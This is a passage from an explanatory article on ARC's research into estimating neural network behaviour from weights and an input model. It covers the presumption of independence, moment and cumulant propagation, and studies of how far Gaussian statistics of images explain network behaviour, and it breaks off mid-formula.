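# Including a model of the inputs in explanations of neural network behaviour

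## Why does an explanation of a network need to describe its inputs?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into other numbers, such as a score for each label that might apply to the photograph. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on average, but that average depends on the inputs as well as the weights. With the same weights, a network may label holiday photographs almost perfectly and fail on X-rays.

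An explanation of a network's average behaviour therefore has to account for both the weights and the inputs, and the inputs have complex structure. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and related words tend to appear together. Researchers, several of them at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have proposed including a description of the inputs in the explanation, alongside the account of the weights.

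### Networks and their averages

Most networks consist of layers of many small units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Without the nonlinear function, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The nonlinearity lets a network compute very complicated functions, but it also makes the network hard to analyse. Below, x is an input, M is the whole network and M(x) is its output.

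The *input distribution*, D, gives the probability that the network receives each possible input. A researcher can write D down for an artificial problem, but for a camera or a chatbot, people know D only through samples, which are the photographs or messages received so far.

The quantity to be explained is the average of f(M(x)) over inputs x from D, where f turns the network's output M(x) into the number of interest. If f is 1 when the output has some property and 0 when it does not, the average is how often the property occurs. If f measures the distance between the output and the right answer, the average is the network's loss, which training is meant to reduce. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, f is a second program that inspects the network's output and returns 1 if it would be catastrophic, so the average is the rate of catastrophes.

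### Sampling, proof and deduction

The usual way to estimate such an average is to run the network on a sample of inputs and take the mean of the results. This needs no description of D, because correlations among the pixels of a photograph, for example, affect the result whether or not anyone has noticed them. However, Wu (2025), in the Harvard thesis *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, points out that a test on n random inputs gives almost no information about behaviour with a probability far below 1/n. A sample mean also doesn't explain why the average has the value it does.

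A mathematician might instead prove that f(M(x)) stays below some bound for every possible x. The average then stays below the bound too, whatever D is, so this kind of proof needs no description of the inputs either. But the bound must also hold for images of pure static and other inputs that never occur, so it may be far above the average. Such proofs are also very hard to find. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, doubt that there is good reason to expect them even for very simple properties of very small networks.

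ARC's alternative is a *mechanistic estimate*, a prediction of the network's average behaviour deduced from its weights, without running it on samples. The argument behind the estimate, called a *heuristic explanation*, is formal like a proof but does not guarantee its conclusion, so the estimate may be somewhat off. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example in *Competing with sampling* makes the idea fairly clear. Suppose a network reads n bits, and a crude argument from its structure gives an average output of 0. The network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. The mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing yet connects the hundred known results to the untested inputs. If the network really does always output 1, the estimate should reach 1 only once someone explains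 why.

Rare events show why an explanation of a network needs to describe its inputs. The Alignment Research Center imagines a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the rate of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this rate by sampling would take something like 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the conditions separately would take only about three million, and knowing their structure might reduce that further.

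The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent over inputs from D, which is a claim about D as much as about the network. If all three tend to arise from the same unusual kind of message, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The dependence on D is general. Wu describes the deduction as a chain that starts with the distribution of the inputs. From that, one computes an approximate distribution for the first layer's activations (the numbers its units produce), then one for the next layer, and so on to the output. The weights determine every step after the starting point, because they determine what the network does with a given input but not how often that input occurs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework and how often for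 advice about relationships, which nobody can deduce and someone has to measure.

So a mechanistic estimate needs a stated starting point, called the *input model*. This is the description of the input distribution that an explanation contains and reasons from. It is distinct from D and may be crude or wrong. For any real source of data, it will leave something out. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, that the default guess about a network should be based on "some compact representation of the data distribution".

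### The presumption of independence

Even a perfect description of the input distribution D would not make the calculation easy. A layer of 256 units, each either on or off, has 2²⁵⁶ possible states, and no computer can store a separate probability for each. Anyone making the estimate therefore needs a rule for how to treat quantities whose relationship is unknown.

The rule that Christiano and colleagues set out is the *presumption of independence*. If X and Y are two quantities with known averages, and there is no information about how they are related, take the average of their product to be the product of their averages:

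E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The justification is only that some guess is necessary and, without further information, there is no more reason to expect the two quantities to rise together than to expect one to fall as the other rises. Once somebody points out a relation between X and Y, we correct the estimate by adding their covariance, which measures how far they vary together. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way, and the paper credits an earlier blog post by Terence Tao with stating the principle in essentially the same form.

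The first example estimates how many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19, there are up to some large number N. A random number x in that range is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. If the two events are presumed independent, the chance that both numbers are prime is 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. The estimate improves as people notice relations between x and x + 2. If x is prime, it is almost certainly odd, so x + 2 is odd as well and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Other relations lower the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

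The estimate grows without limit as N does, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. But according to Chip.pl's Polish report *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (September 2026), mathematicians had by then proved only that some gap of at most 186 between primes occurs infinitely often.

The same reasoning fails badly for primes that differ by one instead of two. The first estimate is again N/(ln N)², so we would expect infinitely many pairs, but the only pair is 2 and 3, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. On this view the rule is provisional, and the estimate was reasonable until somebody noticed the even numbers.

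Some relations of this sort in a network come from the computation itself. Christiano and colleagues show this with a small logical circuit that has three independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Under the presumption of independence, each earlier gate has a 3/8 probability of outputting 1, so the last gate has a probability of (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, a little under a half. Running all eight possible inputs shows that the true probability is 2/8. The estimate is too high because the two earlier gates share an input and so usually agree. Since the circuit's inputs are independent, the error comes from ignoring the wiring, and it can be corrected by finding the shared input in the circuit diagram.

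Xu described a heuristic argument to Filan as, in effect, a list of the places where the presumption of independence fails. Adding an entry to the list does not always improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown quantities are each +1 or −1, so that the default estimate of their sum is 0, and someone proves that one of them is +1. The estimate rises to 1. If the other two happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct argument has made the estimate worse. A true but partial description of the inputs can therefore also mislead. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" leaves open the problem of finding a general procedure that accepts good arguments and rejects spurious ones.

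### Pixels and words

With real data, some entries on Xu's list cannot be derived from the network's weights and biases. Suppose a unit in the first layer of an image network receives 20 neighbouring pixels, each counted as 1 when bright and 0 when dark. With weights of 1 and a bias of −19, the unit outputs 1 when all 20 pixels are bright and 0 otherwise. If each pixel is bright 10% of the time, the presumption of independence gives a firing rate of 10⁻²⁰. But the pixels share their lighting, which can make the true rate about 1.5%.

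If the predicted figure were right, the unit would be useless, because nobody would ever see it fire. In fact it fires several times in a few hundred photographs, and the error carries into every estimate for later layers that relies on this unit. The weights and the average brightness of every pixel are the same under both figures. A closer look at the gates was enough to correct the estimate for the logical circuit, but no amount of studying this network would help, because the missing information is about the photographs.

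Text has the same difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests methods for estimating how often a language model (a network that predicts text) gives some rare output. The tests use artificial input distributions, one of which consists of English words. A string from it contains the run "is invent School not found from", which is not a sentence. A unit that fires when "smile" appears a few words after "happy" would fire less often on such strings than on ordinary prose, even if both words were equally common in each. An input model that records only how common each word is would not capture this difference.

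One way around the problem is to choose inputs that really are independent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for plain layered networks with random weights, drawing each input number independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve. This input model is short and exactly true. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best mechanistic estimates sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. This is strong evidence that deduction from weights can work, but it is not evidence about photographs or prose, where researchers can't choose D, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks.

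### Candidates for an input model

Three kinds of input model are available for real data. The first uses *low-order statistics*, which are summaries such as means and covariances that involve only a few input variables at a time. The standard example is a Gaussian distribution with the measured mean and covariance. The second is a generative model, which explains correlations in the data by *latent variables*, unobserved causes such as the lighting of a scene or the topic of a text. It uses a *generator*, a function that turns simple random numbers into realistic inputs. The third is a *feature dictionary*, a learned set of directions that might include one for an edge and another for a patch of fur. A weighted sum of a few of these directions approximates any given input or the network's activations on it.

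The size of each of these input models matters. A complete archive of the training images would describe the inputs in great detail, but almost the only use for it would be to run the network on the images, which is sampling again. At the other extreme, a list of average brightnesses is short but gives 10⁻²⁰ for the unit above. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers the hope that an explanation need be no larger than the network it explains. Its example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and the behaviour to be explained is just a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile". The post calls the hope not quite plausible as a general claim. Under any such size limit, a larger input model leaves less room for the account of the weights. Surprise accounting, which scores an explanation partly by the number of bits needed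 to state it, counts the input model's size explicitly.

A person could write the input model by hand, a separate program could learn it from the data, or it could come from the network under study. The source also matters, because an input model can be accurate and still be worthless as part of an explanation. If it simply included the fact that these 20 pixels are all bright in 1.5% of photographs, the estimate for the unit would be right, but the explanation wouldn't show why.

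## How are input statistics carried through a network?

To predict a network's output from low-order statistics of its inputs, we need to compute the same statistics for each layer's activations in turn. The usual way to do this is *moment propagation*, where a moment is the average of a product of variables, such as E[X] or E[XY]. The idea is older than ARC's research. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the computer scientists Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton gave formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output in 1999, and later researchers used similar formulas to study how uncertainty about an input affects a network's output.

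### One layer at a time

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the general procedure. It represents the inputs by one member of a family of probability distributions that are simple enough to store, then calculates how the first layer changes that distribution. The result usually falls outside the family, so the procedure replaces it with the closest member, a step known as projection. That member becomes the input to the second layer, and the process repeats until the output.

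The choice of family determines what projection discards. With finite lists of inputs as the family, projection would discard nothing, and the procedure would just be sampling again. The most common choice is the family of Gaussian distributions. A mean for each variable and a covariance for each pair of variables specify a Gaussian, which can give some probability to inputs that nobody has seen. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the closest Gaussian is the one with the same means and covariances, so projection keeps these and discards everything else.

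For the weighted sums in a layer, the calculation is exact. Let μ be the list of means of the layer's inputs, Σ their covariance matrix, W the weights (one row per unit) and b the biases. Then the sums have

mean = Wμ + b and covariance = WΣWᵀ,

whatever the shape of the distribution.

The ReLU is harder, because its average output depends on the whole distribution of the sum z that goes into it. The Gaussian assumption fills in what the mean and variance leave open. If z is Gaussian, and μ and σ now stand for its own mean and standard deviation, then

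E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. If μ is many standard deviations above zero, the formula gives almost exactly μ, because z is hardly ever negative. If μ is far below zero, it gives almost nothing. At μ = 0 it gives about 0.4σ, so the average output depends entirely on how much the sum varies. This is how correlations between pixels affect average activations.

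Suppose a unit adds up 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1, and has no bias. The pixels are Gaussian, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they are uncorrelated, the sum has a variance of 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the mean ReLU output is about 0.40. If every two pixels instead have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because they share lighting, the variance is much larger. Counting both orders, there are 9,900 pairs of different pixels, and each adds 0.1² × 0.9, which raises the variance to 90.1. The standard deviation is then 9.49 and the mean output about 3.79. An input model that listed only the mean and variance of each pixel would give 0.40 in both cases.

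With a bias of −3, the gap is much wider. The formula then gives a mean output of about 0.0004 for uncorrelated pixels and about 2.5 for correlated ones, over 6,000 times as much. So a mistake about the covariances can matter most for units we expect to be rarely active.

To continue to the next layer, we also need the variances and covariances of the ReLU outputs, which similar formulas give. If two units' sums have a small covariance c, their outputs have a covariance of roughly c times the probability that the first unit is active times the probability that the second is. When both sums have a mean of zero, each probability is 1/2, so the covariance of the outputs is roughly c/4.

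Projection distorts the distribution of each of these outputs quite badly. With uncorrelated pixels, the unit in the example outputs 0 half of the time and a positive number otherwise. The Gaussian that replaces this distribution has the right mean (0.40) and variance (0.34), but it puts about a quarter of its probability on negative numbers, which a ReLU can't produce. This often does little harm, because the next layer adds up many activations, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many weakly dependent quantities is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. If the quantities are strongly dependent, the sum may not be close to Gaussian.

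### What covariance leaves out

Covariances describe variables two at a time, so they miss structure that appears only in groups of three or more. Suppose each of three pixels is either bright (1) or dark (0). The first two are independent and equally likely to be bright or dark, and the third is bright when exactly one of the first two is. This rule is called *exclusive or*, or XOR. It allows four equally likely patterns, 000, 011, 101 and 110. The number of bright pixels is always even, but the covariances don't capture this. Seeing one pixel gives no information about either of the others taken alone, so every pair is independent and has zero covariance.

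Suppose a ReLU unit adds the three pixels with a bias of −2, so that it outputs 1 when all three are bright and 0 otherwise. Its true average output is 0, because the three are never bright together. Assuming the pixels are independent gives 1/8, and Gaussian moment propagation gives about 0.15. Measuring the means and covariances more precisely would not help, because they are exactly the same for three independent pixels.

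*Cumulants* extend the list of statistics to larger groups. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of a pair is its covariance. The third cumulant of three variables, κ(X, Y, Z), is the part of E[XYZ] that their means and covariances don't account for:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y,Z) + E[Y]Cov(X,Z) + E[Z]Cov(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

For the three XOR pixels, the left-hand side is 0, the product of the means is 1/8 and the covariances are 0, so the third cumulant is −1/8. This distinguishes them from independent pixels, whose third cumulant is 0.

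Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. The joint cumulant of a set of variables is zero if some of them are independent of all the rest. Setting an unknown cumulant to zero therefore naturally extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian.

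*Cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced for arithmetic circuits, carries all cumulants up to some maximum order K through the computation. Setting K = 2 gives the Gaussian method described above. The step for weighted sums is still exact at every order. The ReLU step mixes the orders, so the mean of the outputs depends, for instance, on how lopsided the distribution of sums is.

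Cumulants are difficult to carry through a network because there are so many of them. A set of n variables has nᵏ cumulants of order k, many of them duplicates. A small image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 means, about 600,000 covariances and about 480 million third cumulants.

### Small trained networks

Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) carried out an early test on trained networks in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. They first argued that means and covariances should be nearly enough inside a wide network. If a layer receives N activations and its weights are independent, the third cumulants of its weighted sums shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N and the fourth roughly in proportion to 1/N. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to trained networks. It may also fail in the first layer, which receives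 the raw data.

Their first data set was a continuous version of the XOR problem. The inputs were points in a plane, in four round clusters centred on (±0.5, ±0.5), with diagonally opposite clusters in the same class. Because the researchers had chosen this distribution, their input model was exact. They carried the mean and covariance of each cluster through small ReLU networks and compared the predicted distribution of outputs with the actual outputs on 10,000 test points. The distributions agreed well for both random and trained networks. The errors grew with depth and were somewhat larger after training, but they stayed modest.

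The same data can also be described by a single mean and covariance for each class, rather than for each of the four clusters. Both classes then have a mean of zero and differ only in the covariance between the two coordinates, which is 0.25 for one class and −0.25 for the other. Fischer and colleagues trained networks on each description directly, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss that moment propagation predicted. With either description, the networks classified at least 91% of points correctly, compared with a best possible figure of 97.5%.

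However, the two descriptions led to different solutions. When the researchers switched from the per-class description to the per-cluster one partway through training, the weights began to change about as fast as they had at the start. Switching from the per-cluster description to real samples caused no such increase. So an input model can be true and sufficient for the task, yet still lead to a different solution from the one a network learns from the data itself.

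For real data, they used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and modelled each of the ten digits as a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance. Networks trained on the images in the usual way classified about 94% of the test images correctly. Training on artificial digits drawn from the ten Gaussians lowered this by about 2.4 percentage points, and training on the propagated statistics lowered it by about another 0.9 points. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the input model rather than the approximations inside the network.

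These results show that means and covariances contain most of what a simple network needs to learn to read digits, but not that moment propagation would correctly predict the accuracy of a network already trained on the images, as a mechanistic estimate must. The input model was also much larger than the networks. Its ten covariance matrices for 784 pixels have about three million distinct entries, while the networks had about 80,000 to 110,000 weights and biases.

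On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, training on Gaussian statistics gave slightly better accuracy than training on the images (37.6% against 34.8%). Both figures are poor compared with those of convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Fischer and colleagues suggest that plain networks with thousands of inputs mostly pick up Gaussian statistics, and that this limits their accuracy on photographs.

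They also constructed a task that means and covariances cannot solve, because its two classes have the same mean and covariance but opposite third cumulants. Networks trained on the first two cumulants alone did no better than chance. Adding the third cumulants of the inputs brought the accuracy close to the 96% that ordinary training achieved, even though the later layers still carried only means and covariances. This worked because the first layer's nonlinearity had turned the difference in third cumulants into a difference in means and covariances. If this holds more widely, an explanation may need a detailed description of the inputs but only a fairly crude one of the activations in later layers. However, a two-dimensional toy problem is weak evidence for this.

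### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* uses independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, so all their other cumulants are zero. The network's weights are sampled at random with variance 2/n, where n is the number of units in each layer. The algorithm receives the sampled weights and has to estimate the mean output of that specific network.

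The algorithm replaces each ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it well where the Gaussian puts most of its probability, then computes the cumulants of the outputs from the cumulants of the sums. A few terms are enough for pairs of different units, because in a wide random network their covariance is typically about 1/√n, and its higher powers are tiny. But a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink as the network gets wider, so cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once need special treatment. With this treatment and one related correction, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When the team removed both, the error stopped falling with width.

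To measure the errors, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs and treated the result as the truth. With the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling in networks with two hidden layers of width 256, and 10 to 100 times lower in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that carried fourth cumulants did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the test inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of ten.

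The results were more striking for rare events. The team replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the sum exceeded 3, so the average output became the probability of passing. They compared the K = 3 version of the algorithm with sampling that used a similar amount of arithmetic, enough for 5,695 samples. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, this much sampling is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it remained better than every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

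The simplifications of the inputs and of the weights both matter a great deal. If the inputs were pixels with a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, their shared brightness would add to every first-layer sum in proportion to the total of that unit's weights. Two units with random weights would then usually have a correlation of more than 0.5, positive or negative, however wide the network was. With independent inputs and a width of 256, the typical size of the correlation is about 0.06. The polynomial approximation relies on these correlations being small, and the paper's guarantee of accuracy does not cover the correlated case. The paper lists input distributions known only through samples as a key open challenge.

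Trained weights raise a different problem. Alignment Research Center explains that the algorithm starts with a Gaussian approximation and then tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, which are the ones that matter in a random network. Training can make specific deviations of much higher order important, perhaps one involving a particular group of a dozen units, and there are far too many such groups to track them all.

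ARC suspects that the algorithm would need extra "advice" about which deviations to track, and that each step of training would have to update this advice. The advice might be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doesn't think this would work quite as stated, and it expects trained networks to be much harder to handle than random ones.

The paper includes one small training experiment. The researchers trained a network with layers of 8 units to imitate a random network with layers of 16 units by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network's weights stopped being random.

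### Deeper networks

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to find better methods for the same problem, again with independent Gaussian inputs and random weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that ARC wanted better methods because its own "break down as the depth grows". The input model is exact in every round, so any failure must come from carrying the statistics through the network.

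The first main phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

Pepper (2026), an entrant in the first phase, examined why deduction lost. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* describes a method that carries means, covariances and some of the third cumulants, with corrections learned from other random networks. The method's mean squared error was 3.9 times that of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. Supplying the true means and covariances at every layer reduced the error by a factor of about 22, which would have been enough to beat sampling. Supplying only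 the true means made almost no difference. So the calculation within each layer was fairly good, and most of the error came from inaccurate statistics passed on by earlier layers.

Results for the wider, shallower networks were very different. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports that adding third cumulants to a method that carried only means and covariances reduced the mean squared error by a factor of almost 90. On the contest's score, which combines error and the amount of computation, 504aldo's final method was about 200 times better than sampling.

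These results roughly fit a conjecture in ARC's paper that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. This ratio is 1/8 for the networks in the first phase and 1/64 for those in the second. The paper's networks with four hidden layers of 256 units also have a ratio of 1/64.

### Why ARC considers the approach flawed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed for two reasons that are unrelated to the quality of the input model and would apply even to a very accurate version of the method.

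The method discards information about how the network computed each activation. For example, let h be a function that outputs 0 for half of all inputs and 1 for the other half, in a pattern so complicated that it looks random. The first layer of a network receives x and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the result matches the value it received from the first layer. The two always match, so the network always outputs 1.

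A distribution simple enough to store can't express the relation between x and h(x), so projection after the first layer keeps x but represents h(x) as an independent coin flip. The method then treats the second layer's h(x) as another coin flip. Two fair coins agree half the time, so the estimate is 1/2. Even having the exact distribution of x would not improve this estimate.

ARC suggests noticing that both layers perform the same computation. We could then treat h(x) as a single coin flip that both layers use, which would give the correct estimate of 1. But this requires modelling the activations of all the layers together, instead of discarding each layer once the next has been modelled.

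A joint model of all the activations has the other problem. Every set of activations that occurs in the network comes from some input, so the model can either allow only those sets or also give some probability to combinations that no input could produce.

Suppose the model allows impossible combinations of values, and the network contains a consistency check that recomputes an earlier value and outputs 1 if the two results differ. The results never differ in the real network, but the model includes cases where they do, so it predicts that the check will sometimes fail. If a failed check would drastically change what the network does, the estimate may bear almost no relation to the network's real behaviour.

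Now suppose that the model allows only combinations that some input produces. It then corresponds to a distribution over inputs, and its estimate is exactly right for that distribution, but the restriction rules out some reasonable estimates. In ARC's example, a function has N possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that it outputs 0 for all of them and a 50% chance that it outputs 1 for exactly one and 0 for the rest, and finding out which is computationally hard. A sensible estimate of its average output is 1/(2N). But if the function is always 0, no distribution over inputs gives an average above 0. Since we can't tell which kind of function we have, a model restricted in this way would generally have to estimate 0. It would then miss the sort of rare catastrophic input that ARC wants to account for.

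ARC tentatively suggests dropping the requirement that the estimate come from a probability distribution. The method might instead keep only a list of moments. The list would be acceptable as long as nobody knew of a specific contradiction in it, even if no distribution could have all of those moments at once. ARC mentions the sum-of-squares algorithm, a technique from optimisation, as an example of how this might look.

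In cumulant propagation, if we keep a nonzero third cumulant and set all the higher ones to zero, no real distribution has the resulting cumulants. Treating them as a distribution can produce negative probabilities. Fischer and colleagues regard this as a limitation that needs further work, whereas ARC thinks an estimate may have to tolerate some inconsistency of this kind.

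## How much behaviour on images and text do simple statistics explain?

Moment propagation can be no better than the statistics it starts from. To test whether those statistics are enough without propagating them, researchers create artificial data that share some statistics with the real data but are otherwise as random as possible. They then check whether a network behaves the same way on both.

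Some experiments train a network on the artificial data and measure how well it does on real data. Others train it on real data and then give it artificial inputs. The second method is more relevant to explaining a network, because it changes the input distribution but not the weights. If the network's average output also stays the same, an input model that contains only the statistics shared by the real and artificial inputs is enough to predict that average.

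### Training on artificial photographs

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made several artificial versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For one version, they measured the mean and covariance of the images in each of the ten classes and drew new images for each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. A distribution with nonzero third cumulants must also have nonzero cumulants of higher order, so they used image generators for the other versions. These were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. The generated images reproduce many higher-order statistics of the photographs, but the researchers did not choose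 which ones.

The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on each version from the same initial weights and tested it on real photographs. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of images, here 128. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as one trained on photographs. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for the GAN images and about 2,000 for the diffusion images. Fifty steps is very early in training, because it covers only 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set, and the full run went through the whole set 200 times.

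A network first uses low-order statistics to tell classes apart, and higher-order statistics affect it only later. Refinetti and colleagues call this a *distributional simplicity bias*. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) had already reported that networks begin by learning an essentially linear classifier, but that is a different idea, because a network can start to use higher-order statistics without computing a more complicated function.

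Refinetti and colleagues show this with a single unit that learns to separate points in one rectangle from points in another. Its decision boundary is always a straight line, so training can only move that line. At first, the unit's weights are roughly proportional to m, the difference between the two class means. Later they approach Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the within-class covariance, because the points spread out more in some directions than in others. Finally, the inputs' fourth cumulants move the line towards the position that separates the rectangles perfectly.

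The same order of learning appeared in other convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also appeared in a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify a much larger set of photographs, so random initial weights can't fully explain it.

But how good an input model needs to be depends on the network. A plain two-layer network trained on the Gaussian images eventually did better on real photographs than one trained on the GAN images. LeNet, an early convolutional network, did better when trained on the GAN images. This fits Fischer and colleagues' suggestion that plain networks mostly learn Gaussian statistics from photographs.

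The GAN and diffusion images almost certainly have different third and fourth cumulants, yet networks trained on them stayed equally accurate long after those trained on the Gaussian version had fallen behind. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant affects learning at that stage. If so, an input model could leave out most of the higher-order statistics, but nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which ones to keep.

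### Testing on artificial photographs

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones at many points during training. They reasoned that if a network uses only means and covariances, then editing one class's images to match the means and covariances of another class should change the network's answer, and deleting all other statistics should not reduce its accuracy.

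To edit an image x from class P so that it matched class Q, they used the formula

T(x) = A(x − μ_P) + μ_Q,

where μ_P and μ_Q are the mean images of the two classes. The matrix A gives the edited images the covariance of class Q while changing them as little as possible on average. They also tried a milder edit that changes the distribution of each pixel separately. After this edit, a Pekinese dog with the pixel distributions of goldfish is still recognisably a dog, with a reddish tint to its fur.

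After 1,024 steps of training on CIFAR-10, one type of convolutional network assigned over 40% of the images with edited means and covariances to the new class. Random guessing would give 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would usually choose the original class. By the end of training, at 65,536 steps, the share assigned to the new class was often below 10%.

The deletion test used images drawn from the most random distribution with the required statistics, which is the Gaussian when only the mean and covariance are fixed. Accuracy again rose and then fell. It peaked earlier and lower on images that kept only each pixel's distribution than on images that also kept the covariances. Early on, some networks were more accurate on images with independent pixels than on real ones. Network size made little difference.

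The decline was very small for MNIST's handwritten digits, where images with the right means and covariances still look like digits. But the corresponding CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs. An input model with only low-order statistics may therefore be adequate for a trained digit classifier, even though it fails for a trained photograph classifier.

Belrose and colleagues suggest a reason for the change during training. If the loss L is a smooth function of the input, we can expand its average around the mean input μ:

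E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) · ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ + terms with third and higher moments.

Each term in the expansion multiplies a moment of the data by a derivative of the loss, which depends on the weights. Before training, the derivatives have no particular relation to the data, and the higher terms should shrink quickly. Training aligns the derivatives with the moments, so previously negligible terms can become important. This is an intuition, not a proof, and the expansion applies only to smooth approximations of ReLU networks, since the networks themselves are not smooth. But it is consistent with ARC's expectation that trained networks will be much harder to handle than random ones.

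### When Gaussian data are an exact substitute

Mathematicians have proved that Gaussian data can sometimes replace real data without changing the result. This principle, known as *Gaussian equivalence* or Gaussian universality, mostly concerns linear predictors, which give each input a score w·x, where x is a long list of features and w is a list of weights fitted to examples. The features may be pixels, or the outputs of a network layer whose weights stay fixed. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe replacing the features, and the hidden quantity that determines the right answers, with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. When there are many features and many examples, the training and test errors should stay the same.

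This can work for two main reasons. If the loss is the squared error (y − w·x)², multiplying it out gives terms with at most two variables each, so for any fixed w the average loss depends only on the means and covariances of the data. For other losses, the argument relies on the central limit theorem, since the score is a sum of many terms that may be small and only weakly related.

Researchers have proved the principle in several settings. In one, the features come from a layer of random weights, and the numbers of inputs, features and examples grow in proportion to one another. Wen and colleagues report that numerical studies have also found the principle remarkably accurate for real data and for features taken from trained networks.

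The argument from the central limit theorem fails when the weights single out a direction in which the data are far from Gaussian. Fitting the weights can easily cause this, because such a direction may be exactly the one that predicts the right answer. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, give a formula for the score on a new input:

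w·x ≈ μ_w·x + αz.

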